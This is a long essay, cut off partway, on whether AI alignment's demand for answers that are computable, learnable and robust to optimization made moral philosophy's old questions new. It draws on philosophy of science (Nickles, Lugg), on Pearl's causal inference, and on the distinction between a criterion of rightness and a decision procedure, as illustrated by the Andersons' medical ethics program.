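# Whether engineering constraints made alignment's ethical questions new

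## The charge of reinvention and the reply from engineering

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The worry behind it predates the term. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. Gabriel and Ghazavi quote this warning in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) as an early version of the problem.

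Wiener's warning leaves open how anyone would find out what people really desire. Moral philosophers were arguing about that, and about related puzzles, long before anyone had a computer to instruct. Three of their questions keep coming up in writing on alignment:

- What would a person want if they were better informed?
- When preferences change, whose preferences count: those of the person before the change, or those of the person after it?
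- What, if anything, do moral words such as "good" refer to?

Academic ethics, the moral philosophy published in journals and books, has a literature on each of these questions. Many of the people who took them up for AI worked outside universities, and much of the early writing appeared on blogs and on the forum LessWrong. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* describes the forum's members theorizing about the philosophy of language and writing small treatises on decision theory. This led to the charge of reinvention, which holds that alignment writers rediscovered what philosophers had discussed for decades, often without citing them.

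### Who makes the charge

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, helped to found machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral decision-making into computers. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), he said that he and the philosopher Jim Moor were the only people at the institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico, who had been active in machine ethics. Most of those who talked about "value alignment", he said, "had little or no understanding that there had ever been a field" of machine ethics. He later ran three annual workshops for AI researchers and ethicists, where he found that the researchers knew very little ethics and the ethicists did not always grasp the difficulties coming up in AI.

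Davydov makes the charge more bluntly in *AI Alignment is missing the most obvious thing*, a forum draft. He has a doctorate in ethics and spent years on Aristotle and on modern critics of liberal moral theory such as Alasdair MacIntyre. He waited for someone in alignment to mention them. "Nobody did," he writes. On his reading, nearly all of the field assumes either utilitarianism (maximize some total of good) or deontology (obey certain rules).

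Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for a philosophy journal and explained his verdict in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote that a publishable paper makes a significant point, is clear, places itself correctly in the existing literature and has coherent arguments. In his view, the article met only the first of these standards. Decision theory is a separate subject from ethics, so his report is evidence only about how some alignment writers handled a neighbouring literature.

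The record is more mixed than these complaints suggest. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), a paper on AI safety, calls the relation between moral philosophy and value alignment a vibrant area of research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and Bostrom, at least, came from academic philosophy. Davydov's "nobody" is also too strong, since the philosopher Iason Gabriel, in a well-known article on alignment, cites MacIntyre on how to identify a moral expert.

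In one case, the alignment writers made the comparison themselves. By May 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who signs as crazy88 had posted *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* on LessWrong. It compares coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, with the work of a line of philosophers that starts with Henry Sidgwick in 1874. It also cites Wallach and Colin Allen's book on machine ethics. Whatever the people in Puerto Rico knew, the circle around CEV knew both literatures by then, though the comparison came years after the proposal.

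The charge of reinvention combines an accusation of neglect, that alignment writers did not read or cite their predecessors, with one of redundancy, that they asked the same questions. On the evidence above, the neglect was real in places but far from universal. Whether the questions were redundant does not depend on citation, since someone can fail to cite Sidgwick and still ask something Sidgwick never asked.

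Wallach does not press the claim that alignment work is redundant. He told his interviewer that machine ethics and value alignment were "very different projects". Machine ethicists wanted to take first steps with ordinary computers and robots and expected gradual progress from there. The alignment writers started from a machine of very high intelligence and asked how to keep its values in line, and the defence begins with this difference.

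### Three conditions on an answer

The defence is that a machine needs a kind of answer that philosophers rarely had to supply. Its builders must be able to write the answer in a form a program can use, the machine must be able to infer it from the evidence it will have, and the answer must remain sound when a powerful system acts on it. Each of these conditions has a counterpart in ordinary life.

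*Computability.* Suppose a couple asks a friend to seat their wedding guests "so that everyone has a good time". A tactful friend can work with that, but a program can't, because the instruction gives no way to compare two seating plans. If the instruction were "put as few feuding relatives as possible at the same table", a program with a list of feuds could score any plan. This second instruction is an effective specification, a definition precise enough that a program could in principle evaluate it, given unlimited computing power. It may still be far from tractable, which means computable with the time and memory actually available. A hundred guests can be seated in so many ways that no computer could check them one by one.

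*Learnability* is whether a learner can recover the right answer from the evidence it will have. Suppose a house guest sees the host drink black coffee every morning. The host may like it black, or may have run out of milk and not been to the shop. The guest can't find out which by watching more mornings of the same kind.

A stated goal is *robust to optimization* if it still picks out good outcomes when a powerful search is used to find whatever scores highest on it. Consider a call-centre manager who wants customers to get help quickly and pays staff by how short their calls are. Short calls are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the manager values. They may track good service well enough while nobody tries very hard to shorten them, but eventually someone notices that hanging up on customers produces the shortest calls.

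The problems in the three examples don't require a computer, and people in offices and kitchens faced them long before AI. The defence therefore depends on showing that imposing such conditions on the old moral questions changed what would count as an answer.

### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Muehlhauser put the reply in its most general form in 2013, in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on what he then called "Friendly AI", and Muehlhauser was running it in 2013. Muehlhauser's main example is causation. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what. Some held that it was impossible, or possible only by experiment, while others refined ideas such as probability, correlation and the counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise). In the 1990s Judea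 Pearl and others showed mathematically that one can sometimes infer causes from observations alone. Engineers then turned the mathematics into software that makes such inferences in seconds.

Muehlhauser held that each part of the Friendly AI problem lies somewhere on a path from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. People want such a machine to be benevolent, to leave room for moral progress, and to stay beneficent while it rewrites its own code, and these goals are at the philosophical end. He placed Solomonoff induction further along. This formal rule for prediction considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. The mathematics was finished, but engineers had managed only approximations of it for very limited uses. He also mentioned Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, which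 researchers seemed to have mostly turned into mathematics.

He warned that people are good at making mathematics into working devices but much less skilled at "turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out". His example was again Solomonoff induction, which some very sophisticated thinkers had said solved the problem of how to learn from experience, though for fairly subtle reasons it does not quite do so. He thought a mistake of that kind could be fatal in the first AI able to improve itself, and here he quoted Bostrom's description of the work as "philosophy with a deadline".

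Muehlhauser shows that a question can move from philosophy toward engineering, but he names no moral question that had done so by 2013, which leaves a gap in his essay as evidence on the charge of reinvention. His examples of causation, induction and cooperation between like-minded players belong to the philosophy of science and to game theory. The moral items on his list are all still among what he calls "fuzzy philosophical ideas".

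Bostrom's phrase about a deadline also doesn't show that the questions are new, since a very old question can become urgent. A deadline might change which answers help, because a half-finished procedure that works when it is needed may be more useful than a complete theory that arrives later.

Yudkowsky replied more pointedly in a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, writing that the background problem was to find "an effective decision procedure of bounded complexity" that programmers could put into an advanced AI. He imagines a philosophy student who advises a chess programmer to have the program make good moves, and who explains that a good move is a wise and well-informed one that will not later turn out to be a mistake. This is all true, but the programmer can't turn it into code. A more helpful answer would describe a test that a program can run on a board to tell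 whether it is won, from which one can work back to the moves that lead there. On this view, philosophers who define a person's good as whatever an ideally informed version of them would advise leave the same problem unsolved until someone says how to compute the advice. Their theories still appealed to Yudkowsky because they sounded like something one could approximate.

### The machine ethicists had said it first

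The argument that programming demands precision had been made before 2013, in the field that, according to Wallach, alignment researchers had overlooked. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wrote that anyone who wants a machine to make ethical decisions must choose a theory or approach and then make it precise enough to program. They had tried this with a small program for medical dilemmas. They expected ethics itself to benefit, because AI researchers would insist on details that a philosopher could pass over, and they cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest," from a talk he gave in France in 2006.

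If alignment's novelty lies in demanding a computable answer, then machine ethics made that demand earlier. But the Andersons could restrict their problem to uncontroversial cases. They wrote that machines should probably not act at all where ethicists disagree about the right behaviour, and that we should limit machines' contact with people to activities where there is moral consensus. That is sensible advice for a system that reminds patients to take their pills, but it helps little with the machine that alignment writers had in mind, which would be too capable and too widely active for anyone to confine to areas of agreement. If any part of the engineering argument is specific to alignment, it is more likely the part about what happens under strong optimization than the call for precision.

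Making an ethical question precise can also leave part of it out. Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral machines*, accept that putting values into computers has become an engineering problem, but they object to the vocabulary. Utility functions, system goals and agent preferences suit a computer, they argue, but have no ethical significance of their own, so a project that works only with these may have dropped ethics. They would rather aim for machines with something like virtue or moral character. Their objection is nearly the opposite of the charge of reinvention, because they grant that the alignment writers changed the question but suspect that they exchanged it for an easier one. Muehlhauser, writing from inside the project, had already raised the same worry about leaving things out.

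### How the technical and the moral parts depend on each other

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), written at the AI company DeepMind, gives the fullest treatment of how the engineering bears on the ethics. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative part, which values to encode. He then considers what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first, in a way that lets people load in whatever values they like later. If the simple thesis is true, the moral questions can be left until later, and the engineering need not change them.

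Gabriel doubts it. He looks at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward over time. This suits act utilitarianism, on which an agent should do whatever will produce the greatest total happiness. It suits rights less well. A right rules out doing certain things to a person, however large the benefit to others. The most promising technique Gabriel found for building in such limits requires programmers to specify them completely in advance, and even then the system observes them only approximately. Theories in the tradition of Kant are more demanding still, since an agent that follows them must understand what a reason is and be able to test it. Gabriel concludes only that it "seems possible" that the way people build AI will influence which values they can encode. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) offers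 technical support for this conclusion, with designs that meet certain moral demands through components unrelated to reward.

Engineering choices also depend on ethical ones. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing moral principles by having machines learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel replies that this approach still requires moral choices. Someone must decide which people the machine should learn from, whether to leave out the behaviour of those who are plainly unethical, and what makes one system more moral than another. People can also be mistaken about what is right, so a perfect record of what they do and believe would not settle what a machine ought to do. In this case, the engineering leaves the old ethical questions unchanged.

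*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum 2025) takes up Gabriel's point that the two parts of alignment are not independent, and uses a story to argue that moral philosophy is only part of the problem. In the story, philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every robot. A family sends its robot out for the weekly shopping and it never returns, because under the theory a robot should help the world's poorest before it fetches groceries for the comfortable. Even with such a theory, people would still have to decide how far a machine should follow morality, the law, or its owner.

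Gabriel and Ghazavi say that AI is in many ways not special, though its intelligence and autonomy do raise new challenges. One can ask, for instance, whether an AI system could be compassionate, which makes little sense to ask of a hammer. But they are comparing AI with other technologies, and in moral philosophy the question of what it takes to be compassionate is very old.

The reply from engineering has a plausible mechanism, but also a warning from one of its own proponents and very few worked examples from ethics. Alignment writers asked what people would want if they knew more, whose preferences count once preferences change, and what "good" refers to, and they required answers that a machine could compute, learn and safely pursue. Whether the reply succeeds has to be settled separately for each question, by determining whether they asked something moral philosophers had not, or asked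 the same thing and set a harder test for the answer.

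## What makes a question new

Whether a harder test makes for a new question depends on whether the test is part of the question. The reply from engineering assumes that it is. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The conditions that a solution must meet are part of what makes a problem the problem it is.
2. People who build a machine to act on values need answers that are computable, learnable and robust to optimization.
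3. Academic ethics had not set these conditions, so a correct answer to the old question could fail as an answer to the new one.
4. Meeting the conditions changes what the answer says, and not only the labour of applying it.

Therefore the question is new.

Premise 2 needs the least defence, because anyone who builds such a machine will face all three conditions. Premise 3 is partly a claim about history, and checking that part requires reading the literature on each question. Premises 1 and 4 are claims about what problems and answers are. Philosophers of science were arguing about premise 1 in the 1970s, using examples from physics, astronomy and geology.

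### Conditions as part of the problem

In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles (1978) asked how far one can identify a scientific problem with the constraints on its solution. His example was the black-body problem, which occupied physicists from 1859 to 1900. A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, and physicists wanted a formula for how much energy it gives off at each wavelength when it is hot. Gustav Kirchhoff argued at the start that the formula depends only on wavelength and temperature. Others then found that the total energy rises with the fourth power of the temperature, and by 1900 measurements at long wavelengths had ruled out the best available formula. Max Planck's formula of that year satisfied all these constraints. Counting the constraints as part of the problem is attractive because a physicist who knew none of them would hardly have known what to look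 for.

Nickles (1981) defined a problem as the demand that someone achieve a goal, plus a set of constraints. Dardashti (2021), in *A Philosophical Perspective on Problems in Physics*, writes this as a pair, with *G* for the goal and *C* for the constraints. Two scientists can share the goal and disagree about the constraints. Strictly speaking, any change in *C* gives a different problem.

The logician Charles Hamblin had proposed something similar in a 1958 article that Nickles cites. Hamblin held that to know a question is to know what counts as an answer to it, and that wrong answers can count. A quiz contestant who wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia has understood the question, but one who says "blue" has not. By this standard, the chess programmer in Yudkowsky's story and the student who advises him are asking different questions about what makes a move good. The student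 accepts "a wise and well-informed move" as an answer, but the programmer doesn't, because he needs a test to run on the board.

One can dispute this. Suppose two travellers ask a station clerk the way to the platform, and one of them uses a wheelchair. The answer "Up the stairs" is true but useless to that traveller. A defender of premise 1 will say that this traveller was asking for a step-free route, which is a different question. A critic will say that both travellers asked the same question and that one of them got a correct but unhelpful reply. Hamblin's idea can't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what counts as an answer.

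Explaining something, as Nickles's physicists wanted to do, is also different from building something. Elliott (2019), in *Research Problems*, notes that the classical accounts concentrate on intellectual problems and proposes a framework that also covers practical ones. Barseghyan, Patton and colleagues (2024), in *What are problems?*, say a situation is a problem for an agent if it conflicts with the agent's goal and the agent would have some difficulty removing the conflict. This definition is so broad that problems count as new too easily. A philosopher who wants to understand well-being and a programmer who wants to build a safe product have different goals and so different problems, even if the same paragraph in a journal would satisfy them both. The argument's conclusion is about questions, so showing that a new person has a new difficulty is not enough to support it.

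### Ptolemy, Copernicus and the Ice Age

The best-known objection to premise 1 is that it multiplies problems unnecessarily. Lugg made it in 1978, in *Overdetermined Problems in Science*, against the philosopher Harold Brown, who had proposed that a problem's setting is always part of the problem. The setting is everything people take for granted while they work on the problem, such as accepted theories, data and methods. If Brown is right, every change of setting changes the problem. On this view, Ptolemy and Copernicus never worked on the same problem, because Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions and Copernicus put the Sun there. Lugg says this conflicts "to no obvious advantage with common sense". It also makes it puzzling that Ptolemy's problem seems so much closer to Copernicus's than to Darwin's.

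Lugg's main example, from geology, makes the objection harder to dismiss. In the 1830s Louis Agassiz wanted to explain why huge boulders lay far from the rock they came from, why other rocks were polished and scratched, and how certain banks of debris had formed. He argued that floods, floating ice and slides of silt could not have done all this. A great sheet of ice could have, but geologists generally accepted that the Earth had been cooling steadily, which ruled out a colder age in the recent past. Lugg calls a problem like this overdetermined, because no solution is compatible with everything that people accept. Agassiz gave up steady cooling and argued that the temperature had fallen in sudden drops, based on the fossil record, in which whole groups of species seemed to vanish together.

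If the setting belongs to the problem, then Agassiz replaced the problem that had defeated other geologists with an easier one instead of solving it. Anyone who makes progress by giving up a mistaken assumption does the same. Lugg also wants to distinguish overdetermined problems from what Planck called phantom problems, such as the design of a perpetual motion machine, which have no solution in any setting. On Brown's view, nobody could make this distinction. The distinction would matter to a programmer who found that no statement of human values could be computable, learnable and robust at once, since she would want to know whether to drop a condition or abandon the project.

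Brown had noticed the difficulty and called Ptolemy and Copernicus a case of both sameness and difference, though as Lugg remarks, he did not try to say what the sameness consists in. We can explain it with Nickles's division of a problem into a goal and constraints. Ptolemy and Copernicus both wanted to account for the motions of the planets but differed over the constraints, while Darwin had a different goal altogether. Agassiz kept the geologists' goal and dropped one of their constraints. Problems can therefore be the same in some respects and different in others. Premise 1 holds in this weaker form, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that a question with the old goal and new constraints is new in one respect.

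Someone still has to decide which parts of a problem are the goal and which are constraints. Lugg admits that one can describe Ptolemy's problem as accounting for the planets' motions, or as accounting for them with uniform circular motions around the Earth, and he thinks the choice depends on one's interests. Each side of the dispute over alignment can therefore choose the description that supports its view. Critics who say the question is old can describe it broadly, as what people would want if they were wiser, and find it in Sidgwick, while defenders who say it is new can describe it narrowly, as which program would work that out, and find it nowhere in the nineteenth century.

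Lugg suggests a "principle of charity for problems", which favours describing problems in a way that preserves a continuity of interest where the people involved saw one. This is only a rule of thumb, and he adds that charity may occasionally credit a scientist with solving a different problem from the one they claimed to have solved. Still, it puts some limit on how freely problems can be redescribed. Muehlhauser and his co-author gave evidence of a shared goal when they compared CEV with the work of Sidgwick's successors, and a defender of alignment's novelty can't dismiss that evidence just by defining the problem differently.

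### When a condition changes the answer

The solutions that meet the constraints form a set, *T*. Adding a constraint can shrink *T* but can't enlarge it. Dardashti points out that *T* sometimes barely shrinks, because people have only written down an assumption that everyone was already making. At other times the constraint is new and rules out some former solutions, as Premise 3 requires. If moral philosophers had always expected an answer to be usable by someone with limited time and knowledge, then a programmer who asks for a tractable answer has only put that expectation into words.

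Many constraints in physics also differ from an engineer's in that they can't rule out the right answer. The fourth-power law was a clue to the formula Kirchhoff wanted, and it could rule out only wrong formulas. A time limit is a demand rather than a clue, and it can rule out the right answer. Suppose a delivery driver has a pencil and five minutes to find the shortest route past forty addresses. A shortest route exists, but she is very unlikely to find it. She will settle for a decent route, which is a wrong answer to her original question.

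This is a problem for premise 4. If the old question had a single correct answer, adding a requirement can't produce a different correct answer. Either the old answer meets the new requirement or no answer is correct. The driver's decent route became acceptable only because she also stopped requiring the shortest one. A philosopher who believes there is one truth about what is good for a person can argue in the same way that, in alignment, a shortage of computing power doesn't change that truth, and a computable answer that differs from it is false.

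The defender can say that the old question was loose enough to allow several answers and that the new demands narrow them down. Or the defender can admit that the goal has shifted a little, from finding out what is good to finding out what to put into a machine when nobody can write down exactly what is good. Dardashti describes similar moves in physics, where researchers relax a constraint so that more solutions qualify, or replace a problem with a more tractable one whose solution bears on the original.

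Looseness is common. Suppose a will leaves three children equal shares of an estate. If the estate consists of furniture, the executor must have it valued, which takes work but adds nothing to the will's terms. If it consists of a single painting, she must decide whether to sell it and divide the money or let each child have it for four months of the year. The will doesn't specify which, so her decision adds to its terms. Premise 4 is true of an ethical question if programming the answer is like dividing the painting rather than valuing the furniture.

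Making an idea more precise can add content that needs its own defence, as an example from particle physics shows. On the standard calculation that Dardashti presents, the mass of the Higgs boson is left after two enormous quantities cancel to roughly thirty digits. Many physicists think that a good theory should not depend on such an unlikely coincidence. In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice replaced the vague word "unlikely" with a numerical measure of how finely the quantities must be tuned. Physicists can use this measure to compare theories, but they also have to justify using it rather than another. A programmer who replaces "good for a person" with a utility function, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, must likewise justify that choice.

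### From Hume to Pearl

Causal inference, Muehlhauser's example of a question that moved from philosophy to engineering, is a good test of the four premises. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that people who watch one billiard ball strike another see the second ball move after the collision, but never see anything that makes it move. They expect it to move because they have seen such sequences before. Hume also gave rules for judging what causes what, such as that the same cause always produces the same effect.

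Some 250 years later, Judea Pearl and others developed a method that takes a table of observations and returns a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. An observer gets a table of the results but doesn't know how the bell works. In the full table the coins are unrelated, because the second lands heads half the time whatever the first shows. But the coins are related among the tosses on which the bell rang. In those tosses, the second coin always shows heads when the first shows tails, but only half the time when the first shows heads.

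Of the three arrangements of arrows, only the one in which both coins affect the bell produces this pattern. The observer learned this without touching a coin, but she had to assume that no unrecorded factor was at work and that the coins didn't seem unrelated only because opposing effects happened to cancel exactly.

Other patterns leave more causal explanations possible. Suppose two things are related, but the relation disappears among cases where a third thing is the same. The third thing may cause both, or either of the two may cause the third, which then causes the other. More observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

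Pearl's result contradicts the philosophers in Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI who had ruled out learning causes from observation alone. The contradiction means they were addressing the same question, so the goal was old. The requirement that a program be able to run the rule on a table of figures was new, and Hume's rules don't meet it. "The same cause always produces the same effect" doesn't help a program with noisy data, in which hardly anything always follows anything else. Meeting the requirement also changed the answer, which now includes which causal arrangements observation alone can't tell apart. All four premises hold here on the weaker reading of premise 1.

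But Hume also asked what a cause is, beyond one event regularly following another, and what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Pearl's method answers neither question. It takes causal arrows as given, and applying its results to new cases means assuming that the old patterns will continue. Someone who says that Pearl solved Hume's problem is talking only about the part Pearl worked on.

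Philosophers kept working on the question even with the demand for computable rules. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out much of the same mathematics in the early 1990s. Their work shows that philosophers can help change a question even when the pressure to change it comes from computing.

### Three verdicts

The weaker form of premise 1 and the point about which answers are ruled out together give three possible verdicts on any question that alignment writers have discussed.

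- *The same question.* Alignment writers and moral philosophers had the same goal, and the new conditions rule out no answer that the philosophers would have accepted. They may make the answer more laborious to apply.
- *A descendant question.* The goal is the old one or grew out of it, but some answer that would have satisfied the philosophers fails the new conditions, and the answers that pass say something different.
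- *A question without precedent in academic ethics.* No moral philosopher had pursued the goal at all.

The four premises start from an old question and add conditions to it, so even if all four are true, they establish only that the resulting question is a descendant of the old one. A stronger claim would require finding a goal that moral philosophers never had.

The two verdicts require very different evidence. One can show that a question is a descendant by taking a single old answer and pointing to the condition it fails. To show that a question has no precedent in academic ethics, one would have to know that nobody ever asked it in many thousands of books and articles. One overlooked article is enough to refute the claim, and the searcher may not know what words an earlier writer used to discuss the matter. If Wallach is right that most of the people who discussed value alignment in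 Puerto Rico had never heard of machine ethics, their not knowing of a precedent is poor evidence that there was none.

Historians can overlook an idea's forerunners or credit someone who never held it, and Lugg's history of the Ice Age includes examples of both mistakes. Agassiz usually gets the credit for the idea, but A. Bernhardi had argued for vast sheets of ice about five years earlier, and several writers between 1787 and 1802 had suggested that glaciers carried boulders. Anyone who overlooks them will think Agassiz more original than he was. Jean de Charpentier believed that glaciers had moved the boulders but objected to the idea of an Ice Age. The historian Gavin de Beer nevertheless called him its rightful parent, which Lugg attributes to confusing the two hypotheses. People who look for forerunners of alignment in moral philosophy can make de Beer's mistake by assuming that a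 philosopher who used similar words asked the same question.

A precedent may also lie outside ethics. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects in the 1920s, and a historian who looked for Pearl's forerunners only in philosophy journals would have missed him. For alignment's questions, the most likely places to find such precedents are economics, decision theory and the philosophy of language. If economists had already asked a question that moral philosophers had not, the question would still be new to academic ethics, but the people who built AI would not be the first to need an answer.

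## Computability: a standard of rightness and a procedure a machine can run

Moral philosophers have a standard reason for not supplying rules that a computer could run. They distinguish a criterion of rightness (an account of what makes an act right) from a decision procedure (a method for choosing what to do). For example, the heaviest suitcase in a row is the one with the greatest mass, but a porter without scales will lift each in turn or just pick the biggest. He may pick the wrong one even though he knows what "heaviest" means. Similarly, a philosopher's account of what makes acts right might be correct even if nobody could use it to decide anything.

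### Bales and the burning building

The distinction was a way to defend act utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would do more good. Critics called the theory impractical. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A Polish version of his argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), goes through the critics' complaints one by one.

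If someone sees a man drowning and sits down to compare the consequences of helping and not helping, they have in effect chosen not to help. Comparing consequences also leads to a regress. If I must choose between two acts, working out their consequences is a third thing I could do, and considering whether to work them out is a fourth. The philosopher Richard Brandt added the case of a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms at 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most people will comply, that his own gas fire can't affect the war, and that one warm person is better than none. If everyone reasoned this way, the war would be lost.

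Bales replied that these cases show at most that estimating and comparing consequences is a bad way to decide. The right acts may still be the ones with the best consequences. A utilitarian can accept that criterion without calculating, and can instead follow rules of thumb that have worked well before, such as keeping promises. Bales compared the criterion to Newton's laws. A person in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether a jump from the window would be fatal would die in the flames, but nobody concludes that the laws are useless. People who know what makes acts right at least know what to look for and can judge their rules of thumb by it.

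Bales also imagined someone who asks whether to turn up the heating and is told "only if that would do at least as much good as anything else you could do". The questioner objects that this isn't what he wanted to know. Bales insisted that the answer is correct. The questioner still lacks a way to pick out the right act "under practically helpful descriptions", and supplying one is a separate job. Yudkowsky's chess programmer makes almost the same complaint to the philosophy student who tells him that good moves are wise ones.

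J. J. C. Smart, whom Bales quotes, wrote that act utilitarianism was meant to give people a method for deciding what to do, but the distinction between such a method and a standard of rightness caught on. Railton (1984) went further than Bales and argued that someone who cares about good consequences may have reason to avoid thinking about them. For example, an employee who knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise should just ask. Railton then imagined an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. In that world, anyone who wanted the best outcome would try to become a Kantian and perhaps to make everyone forget that consequentialism ever existed. Railton held that consequentialism could still be true there, because the conditions under which a theory is true differ from those under which people should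 accept it. By the time Eggleston wrote *Act utilitarianism* (2014), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, views of this kind were called indirect utilitarianism.

Railton's argument might seem to apply to machines too. Giving a robot a decision procedure is an act with consequences, so the builder should choose the procedure that would have the best results. In the demon's world, she would build a Kantian robot. Only the procedure has to run on a computer, not the criterion she used to choose it. If that is right, requiring computable answers adds an engineering task to ethics without changing its questions.

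### Good moves and won positions

Yudkowsky's chess argument is a reason to think this division of labour can fail. His test for a won position is a computable predicate, meaning a program can run it on the board and get a yes or no. The rules of chess provide such a predicate for checkmate.

To turn this into a full definition of a good move, give every finished game a value, which is 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. Then work backwards. A position with White to move has the highest value among the positions she can move to, and a position with Black to move has the lowest, because Black will choose what is worst for White. In symbols, if *V*(*s*) is the value of position *s* and *s′* ranges over the positions one move later:

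- *V*(*s*) = max *V*(*s′*) when White is to move
- *V*(*s*) = min *V*(*s′*) when Black is to move

A good move for White leads to a position with the same value as her current one. Suppose she has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between a reply that loses and one that draws, so the first move is worth 0. After the second, both of Black's replies lose, so it is worth 1 and White should play it.

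No computer could carry this out from the opening position, because there are far too many possible games. The definition is an effective specification but not a tractable one. It is still useful because a programmer can write a program that looks a few moves ahead and estimates the rest, and then compare its estimates with the exact values in endings where only a few pieces remain.

By Bales's standards, this definition is a criterion and not a decision procedure, because nobody could use it to choose an opening move. The student's "wise and well-informed" is also a criterion, but a program with enough time could apply the first, while no amount of computing power would help it apply the second. Yudkowsky's phrase "an effective decision procedure of bounded complexity" requires both that a program could apply the standard at all and that it could do so with the computing power available.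 He described the "effective" part as the first difficulty, and because that part applies to the criterion itself, philosophers who say that they only ever offered a criterion have not met it.

Railton's own criterion is a fair test, because it already looks like something from a program. He thought that several things were good in themselves, among them happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, and that the right act contributes most to their weighted sum in the long run:

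total good = *w*₁ × happiness + *w*₂ × knowledge + *w*₃ × autonomy + …

Railton gave no weights or units for the goods on his list, and he said that any such list could only be tentative. Suppose a woman can spend Sunday practising the cello or visiting a lonely neighbour. She should practise if beauty has a high weight, and visit if solidarity does. Even a computer with unlimited power could not determine which she should do, because the formula is incomplete. Railton didn't need to complete it, because he was arguing about alienation and needed only a plausible theory of value. Anyone who does complete it has to say something about value that he left open, as the executor had to when the estate was a single painting, so this meets the test for a descendant question.

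A builder can safely keep the standard of rightness in her head only if her machine follows a procedure she has checked. A program that sorts parcels, for example, doesn't need a standard of what is good. Yudkowsky's demand applies to machines that invent their own plans, which have to compare those plans without their builders there to judge each one.

His analogy is also weaker because chess players agree on what checkmate is, whereas nobody has a comparable set of rules for what is right in ethics, and writing one is most of the problem. The chess example shows what an effective answer would look like, but gives no reason to think that ethics has one.

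Yudkowsky also relaxed his own standard. His comment relies on Solomonoff induction as the ideal way for a machine to build a predictive model of a person, but a program can only approximate the predictions of Solomonoff induction, however long it runs. He seems to have wanted a definition that a programmer could begin to approximate, which is a weaker requirement than strict computability.

### A program for doctors

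Philosophers asked whether ethics was computable before alignment writers did. James Moor published "Is Ethics Computable?" in 1995. His later paper, *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006), sorts machines into four classes. Some machines merely have ethical effects when people use them. Others, such as cash machines and autopilots, are implicit ethical agents, because engineers have built safe and reliable behaviour into them. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons about them, and a full ethical agent would also have capacities such as consciousness. Engineers can make a cash machine safe without giving it ethical principles, but an explicit ethical agent needs those principles in a form it can use. By 2006, then, Moor had drawn a line close to the one between machines that sort parcels and machines that invent plans.

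Anderson and Anderson built an explicit agent, and their medical program shows how the demand for precision can affect an ethical theory. They started from W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, any of which can override another. When duties conflict, Ross offered only intuition for deciding which is stronger. A computer has no such intuition, and the Andersons thought relying on it was unsatisfactory for people too, because they tend to judge that the stronger duty is the one that suits them.

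The Andersons took a common dilemma in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment his doctor recommends, and the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to persuade him. Three duties are at stake: respecting the patient's autonomy, not causing or allowing harm, and promoting his welfare. The Andersons scored each option on each duty from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong support, with 0 where the duty is not involved.

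One of their patients refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. He understands the consequences, and the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe. The scores are:

| Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The rows add up to 0 for accepting and +1 for trying again, so a program that weighted the duties equally would recommend pressing the patient. According to the Andersons, medical ethicists would accept his refusal. The Andersons took their correct answers from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 discussion of such cases. The program therefore needed another rule for combining the scores.

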